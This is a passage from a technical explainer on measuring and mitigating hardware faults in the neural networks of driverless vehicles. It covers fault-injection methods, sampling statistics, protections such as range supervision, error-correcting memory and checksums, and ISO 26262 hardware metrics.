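| Radiation beam | Whatever the particles hit in a real chip | Produces real faults, including several wrong values at once | Engineers can't choose or see exactly where a particle strikes |
| Circuit simulation | One bit in one register, at one clock cycle | Shows which faults the circuit masks, and includes control signals | Needs the chip's design and is very slow |
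| Processor instruction | The result of an instruction on a real processor | Produces real crashes | Skips any masking in the circuits below |
| Software model | A weight or an activation | Fast, and works with any network | Ignores the hardware, so it produces almost no crashes |

Fault-injection methods differ greatly in speed. Tonetto and colleagues simulated a complete chip, which took 1 hour and 16 minutes to run the first layer of ResNet50, a common image classifier. At the instruction level, Esposito and colleagues needed about 96 hours for 12,032 runs on a desktop graphics card, or 29 seconds per run. Their software-level campaigns took about 3 hours in total, though on a much larger computer.

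Engineers can avoid most of the slowdown from circuit simulation. A network's arithmetic consists largely of large matrix multiplications, which the chip splits into small tiles. A transient fault strikes while the chip is working on one tile, so Tonetto and colleagues simulate only that tile at circuit level and run everything else as ordinary software. On average, their fault-injection campaigns took 6% longer than software-only ones. The method covers only the chip's grid of multipliers, not its memories or the processor that controls it.

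### How far the levels disagree

Tonetto and colleagues used this method to measure how much software-level results differ from circuit-level ones. They injected nearly 42 million transient faults into ten image classifiers. On average, 2.98% of software-level faults were critical, compared with 0.55% at circuit level, so software-level injection overestimated the critical fault rate by a factor of more than five. One reason is that a corrupted weight in a register has no effect if the chip multiplies it by zero.

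A company can't simply divide its software-level results by five, because the gap varies between networks:

| Network | Critical faults, software level | Critical faults, circuit level | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 0.97% | 0.61% | 1.6 |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.67% | 1.00% | 2.7 |
| ResNeXt32 | 0.60% | 0.11% | 5.5 |
| DeiT-T (a vision transformer) | 9.95% | 0.91% | 10.9 |

DeiT-T looks almost four times as vulnerable as MobileNetV2 in software-level fault injection, but it is slightly less vulnerable at circuit level. An engineer who used the software-level figures to choose between the two networks would be relying on an artefact of the method.

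Circuit simulation also exposes faults that do not exist in the software model. Each multiplier in the grid has a control signal that makes it pass its running total to the multiplier below. If a fault switches this signal on at the wrong moment, it corrupts the results of that multiplier and every multiplier below it in the column. Faults near the top of the grid are therefore the most harmful, and protection would help most there.

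Software-level injection can underestimate the effects of permanent faults, because flipping a single weight poorly imitates a broken circuit that many calculations pass through. Esposito and colleagues compared it with faults that held bits at 0 or 1 in a graphics processor's registers and arithmetic units. No more than 10% of faults were critical at software level, compared with up to 31% at instruction level. In one network, another 47.5% of register faults caused crashes or hangs, which the software-level tests missed.

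They then tried to make the comparison fairer by flipping as many bits in the software model as the stuck circuit had corrupted, but the results still didn't match. With about one bit in 100,000 wrong, flipping bits in the weights cut ResNet18's accuracy to 31%, while faulty arithmetic units cut it to 67%. MobileNetV2's accuracy fell to 67% with flipped bits and 34% with faulty units.

The level at which faults were injected also changed which of three software protections worked best. Esposito and colleagues' results and conclusion disagree about which protection worked best at which level, so their evidence supports the general warning that the level matters better than it supports any particular protection. It is sensible to use software-level injection to find weak layers quickly, then repeat a sample of the tests closer to the hardware before relying on any measured rate.

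### How many runs are enough

Testing every possible fault is rarely practical. *ENFOR-SA* cites a figure of more than 17 million simulations for ResNet-20, a tiny classifier by current standards. *Thales* (2022) reports an exhaustive circuit-level campaign on one small artificial layer, which took 2.6 billion injections and 216,000 hours of processor time.

Engineers therefore test a random sample. To estimate a failure rate *p* to within a margin *e*, they need about

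n = z² p(1 − p) / e²

runs, where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If they expect a rate of 1% and want to know it to within 0.1 percentage points, they need 1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.001², or about 38,000 runs. At 1 hour and 16 minutes each, simulating even one layer on the complete chip that many times would take more than five years.

If engineers have no idea of the rate, they can use *p* = 0.5, which gives the largest sample. For the other layers, *Thales* used a target margin of one percentage point at 99% confidence, for which the formula gives about 16,600 runs per estimate. That margin is nearly useless for an estimated rate of 0.5%, because the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to 1.5%. For rare failures, engineers should set the margin as a fraction of the rate. Estimating a 0.01% rate to within a tenth of its value takes about 3.8 million runs.

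A campaign often finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/n. After 1,000 clean runs, engineers can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.3%, but they can't conclude that it is zero.

These formulas assume that the sample resembles what will happen on the road. Tonetto and colleagues injected 500 faults per layer for each input, so small layers counted as much as large ones. That is fine for comparing levels, but real particles are more likely to strike during the layers that take longest to run. All the injections also used the same 640 photographs. Millions of injections can make an estimate very precise for those photographs, but the estimate may not apply to other conditions, such as a wet street at night.

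### Importance sampling

With random sampling, most runs inject harmless faults. Importance sampling more often picks faults that are likely to cause failures. To correct for this, engineers weight each result by the fault's natural probability divided by the probability with which they picked it.

Suppose that flipping the top exponent bit of a 32-bit number causes a failure 20% of the time, and flipping any other bit does so 0.1% of the time. If every bit is equally likely to flip, the true failure rate is (1/32) × 20% + (31/32) × 0.1%, or about 0.72%. If engineers aim half their injections at the top bit, about 10% of runs fail. To correct for this, they weight each top-bit result by (1/32) / (1/2) = 0.0625 and each other result by (31/32) / (1/2) = 1.94. The weighted average is again 0.72%, but they need less than a third as many runs to reach the same precision as they would if they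 chose bits uniformly.

In *ISimDL*, Colucci and colleagues choose faults this way for real networks. They calculate how strongly the output depends on each weight or activation, and on each bit within it, and sample the influential ones more often. In tests on two small image classifiers, the method found critical faults at up to 15 times the rate of random sampling. In its best setting, 59.4% of the injected faults were critical, a share it reached in fewer than 100 injections. In a separate test on a very small network, it needed 12.2 times fewer processor cycles to find three critical faults in a row.

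The advantage depends on the network. On VGG11, an older design, a crude rule that favours the high-order bits did better than the calculated importance. Colucci and colleagues do not describe weighting the results afterwards, so their 59.4% measures how well the method finds dangerous faults. A company that reported it as a failure rate would make its network look far worse than it is. With weights added, the same runs could also be used to estimate the failure rate.

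### When one wrong frame does no harm

An error in a network's output might not affect the vehicle's movement. If the shuttle misses a pedestrian in one image and finds them in the next, a twentieth of a second later, it may brake just as it would have without the error. To find out whether an error affects movement, engineers run the complete driving software in a closed loop, where the software controls a simulated vehicle and the simulator sends back sensor data that reflect how the vehicle moved.

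*AVFI* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2018) presented one of the first tools for injecting faults into driverless vehicles, at a time when researchers had mostly tested components separately. *Kayotee* (Jha, Tsai and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to Nvidia's driving software and set out a longer chain of outcomes. A fault that isn't masked either crashes the software or silently corrupts data. Corrupted data may lead to a wrong steering, throttle or brake command, which may leave the vehicle with less room than it needs to stop, and this may end in an accident. The paper doesn't include the results because of Nvidia's confidentiality rules.

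Closed-loop simulations vary from run to run, so Kayotee compares each faulty run with the range of values from many golden (fault-free) runs. With only one golden run for comparison, engineers could mistake ordinary variation for the effect of a fault.

*ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) reports results from the same group's successor tool, DriveFI. The group injected 2,400 random faults into the graphics processor while Nvidia's software drove three motorway scenarios. About 1.9% silently changed a driving command and 7.35% crashed or hung the software. None led to a safety violation, which the group defined as coming within a metre of an obstacle or drifting 0.8 metres from the lane centre.

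The researchers give several reasons why none of the injected faults was dangerous. Fresh sensor data arrived 7.5 times a second and replaced the wrong values. The software combined several sensors, so one could make up for another, and its controller smoothed out sudden changes. During most of the ordinary driving, there was also nothing nearby to hit. By the 3/n rule, though, up to about one fault in 800 could still be dangerous after 2,400 clean runs.

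Longer errors were harder to tolerate. In one run with Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, the throttle stayed at its maximum for 30 consecutive frames, about four seconds, and the vehicle could not stop in time. Smoothing and fresh sensor data help much less when the fault keeps producing new errors.

### Searching for the dangerous moment

DriveFI's main contribution was a way to find single-frame faults that cause harm. It compares the free distance around the vehicle with the distance the vehicle needs to stop. If a car cuts in and the margin shrinks from 20 metres to 2, a brief burst of extra throttle can cause a crash, although the same burst ten seconds earlier would not.

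To predict such cases, Jha and colleagues trained a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how the variables in the driving software influence one another. For every frame of a recorded drive, the model estimates whether a given fault would use up the remaining margin. They considered 41 faults, such as deleting an obstacle or setting the brakes to zero. Combining each fault with each of the 2,400 frames in a scenario gives 98,400 candidates, which would have taken 615 days to simulate.

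The model picked out 561 faults across three Apollo scenarios in under four hours. When the researchers simulated those faults, 460 of them (82%) caused a hazard, usually a collision with a pedestrian. The simulations took another 54 hours, which the paper leaves out of its claimed 3,690-fold acceleration. With that time included, the acceleration is still several hundred-fold.

The search shows how much a fault's timing matters. Only 68 of the 7,200 frames contained a critical fault. Many were moments when the software first registered a pedestrian or began to brake, and others were in bends with no vehicle ahead to follow. The results don't give the probability that a hardware fault will cause an accident, because the 41 faults are extreme values that researchers wrote directly into the software, and nobody measured how often a flipped bit would produce them. Engineers could concentrate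 more realistic hardware faults on the 68 frames.

### A real computer on a simulated road

A pure simulation can miss timing effects, such as a processor falling behind when several programs compete for it. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the driving software runs on its own physical computer while a second computer simulates the road. Yuan and Kurdahi used this setup for the FaultGene study, with three to six simulated cameras sending ten images a second.

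Besides the bit flips described earlier, they dropped some of the camera images and measured how often the vehicle completed its task:

| Scenario | 1% of images dropped | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following another vehicle | 99.6% | 99.6% | 97.9% | 94.2% |
| Sharp bend | 100% | 99.6% | 96.3% | 88.8% |
| Overtaking | 97.1% | 87.5% | 73.8% | 54.6% |

With one image in ten missing, the vehicle still followed another car 94% of the time but failed at nearly half its overtaking manoeuvres. Testing only car-following would have missed most of these failures.

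Writing these tests by hand is slow, so Yuan and Kurdahi trained a language model to do it. Given an ordinary driving scenario and a description of a fault, the model writes a program that reproduces the fault's effects. The extra training raised the share of programs that compiled and ran to the end from about 55% to about 89%. The generated tests ranked the scenarios in the same order as the handwritten ones, but the success rates differed. For overtaking with 10% of images missing, the success rate was 62.3% in the generated tests and 54.6% in the handwritten ones, so the generated tests made the vehicle look safer than it was.

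Yuan and Kurdahi estimate that the model cuts preparation from 12 hours to 10 minutes for each type of fault. For 1,000 runs covering 20 types, the total time falls from 440 hours to 203. Almost all of the remaining time is driving, because the rig works in real time and each run takes 12 minutes. The 38,000 runs needed to measure a 1% failure rate precisely would take 317 days on one rig. Hardware-in-the-loop tests are therefore better for checking that known dangerous faults behave as simulations predict than for estimating low failure rates.

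### Corrupting the object list

Engineers can also skip the network and corrupt its output. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, whose framework first appeared in 2025, change the information that perception sends to the planning and control software. They call the resulting false perceptions hallucinations and inject six types:

| Hallucination | What reaches the planner | Effect in the tests |
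|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | A real vehicle is absent | More collisions |
| Blind region | Part of the surroundings is absent | More collisions |
| Phantom perception | A vehicle that doesn't exist | More collisions |
| Latency | Information that is out of date | More collisions |
| Angular drift | Vehicles in the wrong direction | More collisions |
| Linear drift | Vehicles shifted in position | Smaller gaps, but no statistically significant rise in collisions |

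The tests consisted of 18,356 simulations of a vehicle crossing a junction without traffic lights, 9,661 of them with a hallucination. Vehicles sometimes collide in this scenario even without a fault, so the researchers needed many fault-free runs to show that the hallucinations made collisions more likely.

The approach works for any combination of sensors and networks, and a company can keep its results when it replaces the camera. It can also produce objects that aren't there, whereas some earlier methods could only alter real ones. But it provides only part of what engineers need to estimate the risk from a flipped bit. They would also need to inject faults into the network itself to find out how often a flipped bit causes a missed detection and how long the miss lasts. The results also come from a single type of junction, so linear drift might well cause collisions on a narrow road with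 oncoming traffic.

### What a campaign leaves out

Most of these campaigns inject transient (short-lived) faults, one at a time. *ENFOR-SA* covers only transient faults. Kayotee and DriveFI both leave out memory faults, on the assumption that error correction protects memory. Permanent faults need a separate campaign that tests whole drives instead of single frames, because the next image can't correct them.

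Combinations of faults are even harder to test than single faults. A network with 20 million 8-bit weights has 160 million bits that could flip, but about 13 quadrillion pairs of bits. Engineers can sample only a tiny fraction of these pairs, so they need physical evidence about which faults occur together, for instance from beam tests.

A fault-injection campaign can miss a danger if its driving scenarios never expose it. In one of DriveFI's six scenarios, all the other vehicles were in another lane, and the search found no critical faults. None of the six had a vehicle following behind, so a fault that made the car brake violently and unnecessarily would have looked harmless, although it could cause a rear-end crash on a busy motorway. A campaign needs scenarios in which each kind of wrong command could cause harm, and engineers can take these from the hazardous events in the HARA.

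Retraining changes the network's weights and may therefore change which faults do harm. Results about the chip itself, such as which control signals corrupt a whole column, should remain valid, but results about the network need checking again. Rechecking the network alone is practical, since Tonetto and colleagues needed about ten hours per classifier on average. Repeating the vehicle-level tests after every update would be much harder, and a company may have to rerun only the faults that proved most dangerous last time, plus a new random sample in case other faults have become dangerous.

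### Machine learning to choose the faults

Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues (2026), in *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems*, suggest a way to run such repeated campaigns with fewer resources. Their roadmap concerns chips based on RISC-V, an open processor design. They propose reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which choices earn a reward. The program would choose one fault at a time and use each result to choose the next. Its reward would be the gain in diagnostic coverage, the share of faults that a chip's safety mechanisms catch, per unit of resources used.

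Andreasyan and colleagues state that their framework has not been empirically validated, and they leave pilot projects to future work. There is evidence for the broader idea of using a trained model to choose faults, because DriveFI did this successfully in 2019 with a different technique.

The proposed reward also needs more thought, because injecting faults measures a chip's diagnostic coverage without improving it. If the program were rewarded whenever the measured coverage rose, it could learn to inject faults that the safety mechanisms already catch, making the chip look better protected than it is. Rewarding the program for finding faults that escape detection would be safer. Engineers would still need to record how likely the program was to pick each fault so that they could weight the results and recover the true rate.

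## Protecting a network against hardware faults

Once fault injection has shown which faults make the shuttle's network miss people, engineers can add protection. Every method lets some faults through and either needs extra computing time, memory or chip area, or reduces the network's accuracy.

### Keeping activations within their normal range

The most damaging faults usually produce very large values, which activation range supervision checks for. Before deployment, engineers run the network on many ordinary images and record the smallest and largest activation in each layer. In the vehicle, an extra step after each layer replaces any activation outside these bounds with either the nearest bound or zero.

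Suppose the activations in one layer always lay between 0 and 20. If a fault flips the top exponent bit of an activation of 0.75, the value becomes about 2.6 × 10³⁸ and the range check catches it. Replacing it with 0 leaves an error of only 0.75, while replacing it with 20 leaves an error of 19.25. If the same bit flips in an activation of 9 that came from a pedestrian's outline, the value shrinks almost to zero, because that bit was already 1. The new value is still within the range, so the check misses the fault and the network loses that trace of the pedestrian.

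Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested the method on three image classifiers that use 32-bit floating-point numbers. They took the bounds from about 143,000 training images and tested on 1,000 others. Without protection, one random bit flip turned a correct answer into a wrong one at these rates:

| Network | Flip in a weight | Flip in an activation |
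|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| VGG-16 | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| AlexNet | 2.2% | 1.3% |

The bounds flagged about 99% or more of the faults that silently caused a wrong answer. For activation faults in VGG-16, 18% of the alarms were unnecessary because the network still classified the image correctly.

They then injected up to ten faults per image, all in the sign and exponent bits. With ten faults, the unprotected networks gave wrong answers for at least 50% of images when the faults were in weights and at least 32% when they were in activations. Setting out-of-range values to zero cut these rates to about 1% or less for weights and under 0.5% for activations. Setting them to the nearest bound instead worked much less well for weight faults, especially in VGG-16 and AlexNet.

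Range supervision was less effective against faults that produce infinities or invalid numbers. With ten weight faults, these values still appeared for 22% of images in VGG-16 and 26% in AlexNet. A computer can easily detect them, but it must then repeat the calculation or hand over to something else.

Geissler and colleagues give no running times, because these depend on how efficiently the software framework carries out each step. In their framework, replacing an out-of-range value with the nearest bound takes one operation, and replacing it with zero takes three. Neither method requires retraining the network.

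They also retrained ResNet-50 on traffic-camera images and counted a mistake as critical if it made a road user look less vulnerable, for example by classifying a pedestrian as a car or as background. Without protection, up to about 41% of the wrong answers from weight faults were critical, as were up to about 78% of those from activation faults. The most common critical mistake from weight faults was classifying a pedestrian as a car, and setting values to zero prevented more than 99% of these mistakes. It also prevented more than 91% of the most common critical mistakes from activation faults.

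These results support a safety argument based on a formula for risk, which adds up the following product over all types of fault:

P(failure) × [(1 − P(detection)) + (1 − P(mitigation))] × severity

The experiments provide evidence that the check detects harmful faults, that replacing the values repairs most of them, and that the remaining mistakes are no more severe than before. But the argument takes P(failure), the chance that a fault occurs, as given, so it supports a relative reduction in risk and not a rate per hour. It also assumes that the vehicle has a fallback, such as an emergency stop, for infinities and invalid numbers. Finally, it depends on the recorded range, because an unusual street scene could exceed the bounds without any fault, although they caused no false alarms on the fault-free test images.

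### Transformers and 8-bit networks

In a transformer, checking only the usual activation layers leaves the attention blocks unprotected. In *Global Clipper*, Syed, Paulitsch and colleagues (2024) added range checks to the linear layers inside those blocks and tested two transformer-based object detectors on everyday and driving images. For DINO-DETR, the share of images with faulty detections fell to nearly 0% for activation faults and below 3% for weight faults. Lite-DETR needed a mixture of setting out-of-range values to zero and replacing them with the nearest bound, which cut the share for activation faults from 4.5% to 0.5%.

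Both studies used 32-bit numbers, but the 8-bit integers common in vehicles leave hardly any room for abnormal values. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) reports that in 91% of the activation layers tested, the recorded bounds were the smallest and largest values the format allows. A wrong activation in those layers almost always passes the check. Geissler and colleagues' figures are therefore weak evidence of how well range supervision would protect an 8-bit pedestrian detector.

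### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits alongside the data. When the chip reads a block, it recalculates the check bits and compares them with the stored ones. With the most common code, the pattern of differences identifies any single flipped bit, which the chip then corrects. The code also detects any two flipped bits, but can't locate them. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) reports that graphics processors typically store 16 check bits for every 256 bits of data, an overhead of 6.25%.

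In the stacked memory that data centres use for AI, a single defective driver circuit can corrupt 32 bits at once. Ko and colleagues cite a 54-day training run at Meta on 16,384 graphics processors, which uncorrectable memory errors interrupted 72 times, or about 3,400 FIT per processor. Vehicle computers generally use other kinds of memory, so their rate will differ. A driverless vehicle still needs a plan for errors that its memory detects but can't correct, because it may be in the middle of a junction when one occurs and can't simply restart as a data centre job can.

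RangeGuard uses the same 16 check bits to protect the approximate size of each value instead of its exact bits. It divides the possible values into a few ranges and encodes which range each value belongs to. If a fault moves a value into another range, the memory controller works out the correct range and substitutes a typical value from it. For example, a weight of 0.3 that a fault has changed to 10³⁸ might be replaced with 0.5.

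In simulations with clustered faults, this method kept the language model Llama-3.1 close to its normal accuracy with up to one bit in 10 million wrong. The unprotected model began to fail at about one-thousandth of that rate. For ResNet-50, the improvement was about tenfold. The simulated slowdown was 0.008%, but the method needs a new memory controller.

*Zero Memory Overhead Approach for Protecting Vision Transformer Parameters* (2025) replaces the lowest bit of each weight with a parity bit, so it needs no extra storage. The parity bit can detect one flipped bit in a weight, but not two.

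No memory code protects the arithmetic, because the memory stores a wrong result with check bits that match it.

### Running the calculation twice

Lockstep processors catch such arithmetic errors, but comparing two results doesn't show which one is right. Ma and Bloom (2026) point out in *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* that with three results, the chip can take a majority vote and keep running, but this requires more than three times the area and power.

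Engineers can instead run the network twice on one chip. This takes no extra hardware but doubles the computing time. If the shuttle's network needs 30 milliseconds per image, two runs take 60, which is too slow for 20 images a second. Repetition also misses lasting errors, because both runs read the same corrupted weight and may send the same numbers through the same broken multiplier.

### Checksums on matrix multiplication

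A checksum tests a matrix multiplication without repeating it. If matrix A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and matrix B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), whose entries add up to 41 and 93 respectively.

The chip can also calculate these two sums from the row sums of B, which are 11 and 15. Multiplying A by those row sums gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. If a fault changes the 22 to 30, the top row of the product adds up to 49 instead of 41, so the chip detects an error of 8 in that row.

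To find the column, the chip can compute a second sum in which each entry is multiplied by its column number, a technique that *V-ABFT* (2026) describes. The top row should give 19 + 2 × 22 = 63, but now gives 79. The difference is 16, twice the error of 8, so the error is in the second column. Subtracting 8 from that entry restores the 22.

For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the basic check takes less than 0.1% as many operations as the multiplication. It misses errors that cancel out, such as one entry that is 8 too high and another in the same row that is 8 too low. It also misses a corrupted weight if the chip calculates B's sums after the corruption. Engineers can avoid this by calculating the sums before deployment and storing them in protected memory.

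With integers, the two sums match exactly unless there is a fault, so checksums suit 8-bit networks, where range supervision is weak. With floating-point numbers, rounding makes the sums differ slightly even on a healthy chip, so engineers need a threshold. *Calibrating the Checksum* (Khosla, 2026) measured these differences for bfloat16 on one graphics processor and set a threshold that should cause one false alarm per million multiplications. The check then caught 76% of single flips in exponent bits, short of the 90% target set beforehand, and none of 600 samples with flips in the lowest fraction bits. Missing the low-bit flips matters little because they rarely change a network's answer.

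Even that false-alarm rate is high for a vehicle. If a network does 100 matrix multiplications per image and processes 20 images a second, it will raise a false alarm about every eight minutes. The shuttle can't stop each time, so it should first repeat the flagged multiplication.

Faults in real chips may be harder to catch than injected ones. Khosla cites a 2025 study by Jeffrey Ma and colleagues in which checksums using 32-bit numbers missed the corruption on 14 of 15 faulty production machines. The errors were apparently small enough to look like rounding errors.

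Attention layers combine several multiplications with a softmax step, which ordinary checksums don't cover. *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos, 2025) derives one checksum for the whole layer. In simulations, the checksum detected 97% to 99% of injected faults and missed at most 0.5%, with false alarms making up the rest. It added about 5% to the circuit's area and less than 2% to its energy use.

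### Training the network to tolerate faults

In fault-aware training, developers flip bits while the network is learning so that it relies less on any single value. This does not make the finished network slower to run, but it does not detect faults either, so engineers still need another method to discover a failing chip.

Vinck, Jonckers and colleagues (2025) tested fault-aware training on two small 8-bit image classifiers in *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training*. If they accepted a 1% loss of accuracy, one network tolerated three times as many faults as before and the other just over 50% more. Neither lost accuracy when there were no faults.

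The researchers excluded faults in the 32-bit numbers that even an 8-bit network uses for its running totals, because those faults made training unstable. They assumed that hardware would protect these numbers, which were also the parts most sensitive to faults. Training therefore helped with the milder errors, but other methods had to handle the worst ones.

Ma and Bloom add a repair step for networks that output quantities such as distances. Clipping suits these networks less well, because the size of each value matters. Training pushes each layer's weights and activations towards smooth patterns, so that a corrupted value stands out and the software can rebuild it from its neighbours. In simulations on six datasets, with the error allowed to grow by 5%, the network could run about twice as long before its weights needed reloading, compared with 1.6 times as long using an ordinary error-correcting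 code. The networks were small, and the simulations covered only faults in stored weights and biases.

### Protecting only the sensitive parts

Duplicating a whole network mostly repeats calculations in which faults rarely do harm. Suppose 3 of a network's 50 layers take 10% of the computing time but account for 80% of the harmful faults. Duplicating only those layers would catch most of the harmful faults and add 10% to the computing time, compared with 100% for full duplication. The network would remain unprotected against the other 20% of harmful faults.

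Zhang and colleagues propose selecting individual neurons and bits to protect. Their chip design recalculates the most important neurons on a separate unit and duplicates only the circuits that handle high-order bits. In *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026), checksums on selected layers of language models recovered most of the accuracy lost to faults, with a fraction of the computation needed to check every layer. *Adaptive Soft Error Protection for Neural Network Processing* (2024) also adjusts the protection to each input, which reduced the extra computation by 42% on average compared with a fixed choice.

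The savings depend on a correct ranking of the parts, which may differ between software-level and circuit-level tests and may change after retraining.

### Working around a permanent fault

A chip can stop using a permanently broken multiplier, which is less wasteful than correcting its errors one at a time. *Migrate Computation, Not Data* (2026) cites earlier work in which faults in 0.012% of units, or about eight in a 256 × 256 grid of multipliers, were enough to halve a network's accuracy.

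The chip first has to locate the fault, usually with a built-in self-test that runs known inputs through each part. It can then replace the broken unit's output with zero, give the work to a spare, or move important weights elsewhere. A fault that appears between two self-tests causes errors until the next one.

Moving weights doesn't always help. *ARMOR-IMC* (2026), which concerns experimental chips that calculate inside their memory, reports that moving weights raised accuracy from 17% to 34% when 90% of the bits in one layer were exposed to faults. An accuracy of 34% is still useless for driving. In another layer, with milder faults, moving weights lowered accuracy from 61% to 58% because the only places they could go were poor ones.

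*Algorithmic Strategies for Sustainable Reuse of Neural Network Accelerators with Permanent Faults* (Ait Alama, Sakpal and colleagues, 2024) describes ways to keep using a faulty accelerator. If the top exponent bit on a wire is stuck at 0, the software can scale every value on that wire to below 2, where that bit is 0 anyway, and reverse the scaling afterwards. In simulations, the techniques restored image classifiers to nearly their original accuracy and took 17.8% more time on average. The paper gives no remedy for an exponent bit stuck at 1, which does far more damage.

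### A second network or another sensor

Engineers can also compare the outputs of two different networks. If the networks run on separate chips with separate power supplies, a flipped bit in one does not affect the other. A single drop in voltage could corrupt both if they share a chip. Syed and colleagues note that running several networks takes substantially more computation.

Different networks disagree even when the hardware is healthy, so a disagreement alone is poor evidence of a hardware fault. Suppose two networks each miss 100 of 10,000 pedestrians. If developers trained both on similar images, with few people in wheelchairs or dark clothing, the networks might share 40 misses instead of the one expected by chance. Comparing their outputs would make the wrong answer look more reliable for those 40 people. The networks would disagree about another 120 people, whom only one of them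 misses.

The shuttle can brake if either network reports a person. This protects the 120 that only one network misses, but not the 40 that both miss, and the shuttle also brakes whenever either network falsely detects a person. Training the networks on different data reduces the number that both miss. Adding radar or lidar usually reduces it further, because darkness and unusual clothing affect those sensors differently, although a parked van can hide a person from all the sensors.

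### Checks across images

A pedestrian can't vanish between two images. At 30 km/h, someone standing 14 metres ahead of the shuttle should be 13.6 metres ahead in the next image. If the network stops detecting them, the tracking software can keep them on the object list for, say, five more images. This takes very little computation and covers most brief errors. In the DriveFI experiments, new sensor data gave similar protection.

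The check fails if a weight is corrupted, because the network may keep missing the person after the five images have passed. It also can't help with someone the network never detected. Keeping objects for longer would cover longer errors, but the shuttle would then brake for people who had already walked away.

To detect lasting errors, engineers can run a stored test image through the network once a second and compare the output with the correct one. If the network processes 20 images a second, this uses about 5% of the computing time. The test would probably have detected the failure in Kučerák and colleagues' experiments, where a vision chip lost most of its accuracy without reporting an error. It can still miss a fault that affects only images of a different kind from the test image.

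### A simpler monitor that can stop the vehicle

A monitor on a separate computer can collect the alarms from all these checks and also run a simple test, such as checking whether lidar shows anything solid within the shuttle's stopping distance. If necessary, it starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over. Because the monitor doesn't have to recognise pedestrians, engineers can write it as conventional software and develop it under the ordinary rules of ISO 26262.

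The monitor has little time to respond to a fault. Suppose the shuttle is travelling at 30 km/h towards a pedestrian 20 metres away and can brake at 4 m/s². It needs about 9 metres to stop, which leaves about 1.4 seconds to notice the fault and start braking. Repeating the calculation for one image takes 0.05 seconds, and reloading the weights might take half a second, so there is time for both. If the pedestrian is only 10 metres away, the monitor has 0.16 seconds, which is enough to repeat the calculation but probably not to reload the weights. The monitor should therefore start slowing the shuttle as soon as a repeated calculation confirms the alarm, and reload the weights while it slows.

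Lidar won't detect every danger, and a monitor that stops the shuttle too readily creates others, such as rear-end collisions or a blocked fire engine. The monitor also needs its own way to command the brakes, because the shuttle may not stop if the command has to pass through the faulty computer.

### Choosing a combination

| Method | Main faults it misses | Cost | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
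| Range supervision | Wrong values within the normal range | One to three simple operations per value | Convolutional classifiers (Geissler and colleagues); transformer detectors (Syed and colleagues) |
| Error-correcting memory | Arithmetic errors; many large memory faults go uncorrected | 6.25% more memory | With range codes: ResNet-50 and language models (Ko and colleagues) |
| Duplicated calculation | Faults that affect both copies | Twice the hardware or time | Works with any type of network |
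| Checksums | Small errors in floating-point networks | About 5% more circuit area for attention layers | Attention layers (Titopoulos and colleagues); bfloat16 multiplications (Khosla) |
| Fault-aware training | Large errors; raises no alarm | Longer training | Small 8-bit classifiers (Vinck and colleagues); small networks that output quantities (Ma and Bloom) |
| Selective protection | Faults in the unprotected parts | A fraction of full protection | Language models (*Not All Errors Are Equal*) |
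| Working around faulty units | Transient faults; faults not yet located | 17.8% more time in one study | Fully connected and convolutional classifiers (Ait Alama and colleagues) |
| Second network or sensor | Weaknesses that both share | A second network, chip or sensor | Depends on the pair |
| Checks across images | Lasting errors | Very little computation | Complete driving software, in simulation (Jha and colleagues) |
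| Separate monitor | Dangers its simple test can't detect | A second computer; unnecessary stops | Depends on the vehicle |

For an 8-bit pedestrian detector, a sensible starting point is error-correcting memory for the weights, exact checksums for the multiplications, and a separate monitor that can stop the shuttle. Range supervision helps more in a network that uses floating-point numbers.

Engineers can't calculate the combined effect of several protections by multiplying their published improvements, because the protections may catch the same faults. If error-correcting memory already repairs nearly all the flipped exponent bits in the weights, a range check that catches the same flips adds little, even if it reduced failures fiftyfold when tested alone. Engineers have to repeat the fault injection with all the protections switched on and include faults in the protections themselves.

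## Turning fault measurements into evidence under ISO 26262

Suppose fault injection shows that 1% of the faults in the shuttle's memory make its network miss a pedestrian, and that a check catches 99% of those. An assessor can't judge from these percentages alone whether the shuttle meets ASIL D, because Part 5 of ISO 26262 also limits failures per hour of driving. Engineers have to combine their measurements with the fault rate and justify every number in the calculation.

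### The three hardware metrics

Part 5 classifies hardware faults by how they can affect a safety goal. A single-point fault violates the goal by itself, in hardware that has no safety mechanism. A residual fault also violates the goal by itself, in hardware that has a safety mechanism that does not catch the fault. A multiple-point fault violates the goal only in combination with another, independent fault. A safe fault does not significantly raise the probability of violating the goal.

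The single-point fault metric (SPFM) is the share of the total failure rate that does not come from the first two kinds:

SPFM = 1 − Σ(λ_SPF + λ_RF) / Σλ

Here λ_SPF and λ_RF are the rates of single-point and residual faults, and the sums cover all the safety-related hardware. *ISO 26262 Fault Metrics Intro* also gives an equivalent form, Σ(λ_MPF + λ_S) / Σλ, which uses the rates of multiple-point and safe faults instead. The second form shows that a company can raise its score by classifying more faults as safe.

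The latent fault metric (LFM) concerns faults that stay hidden, such as a broken comparator in a lockstep pair. The car drives normally until one of the processors also fails, and then nothing raises the alarm. The formula is

LFM = 1 − Σλ_latent / Σ(λ − λ_SPF − λ_RF)

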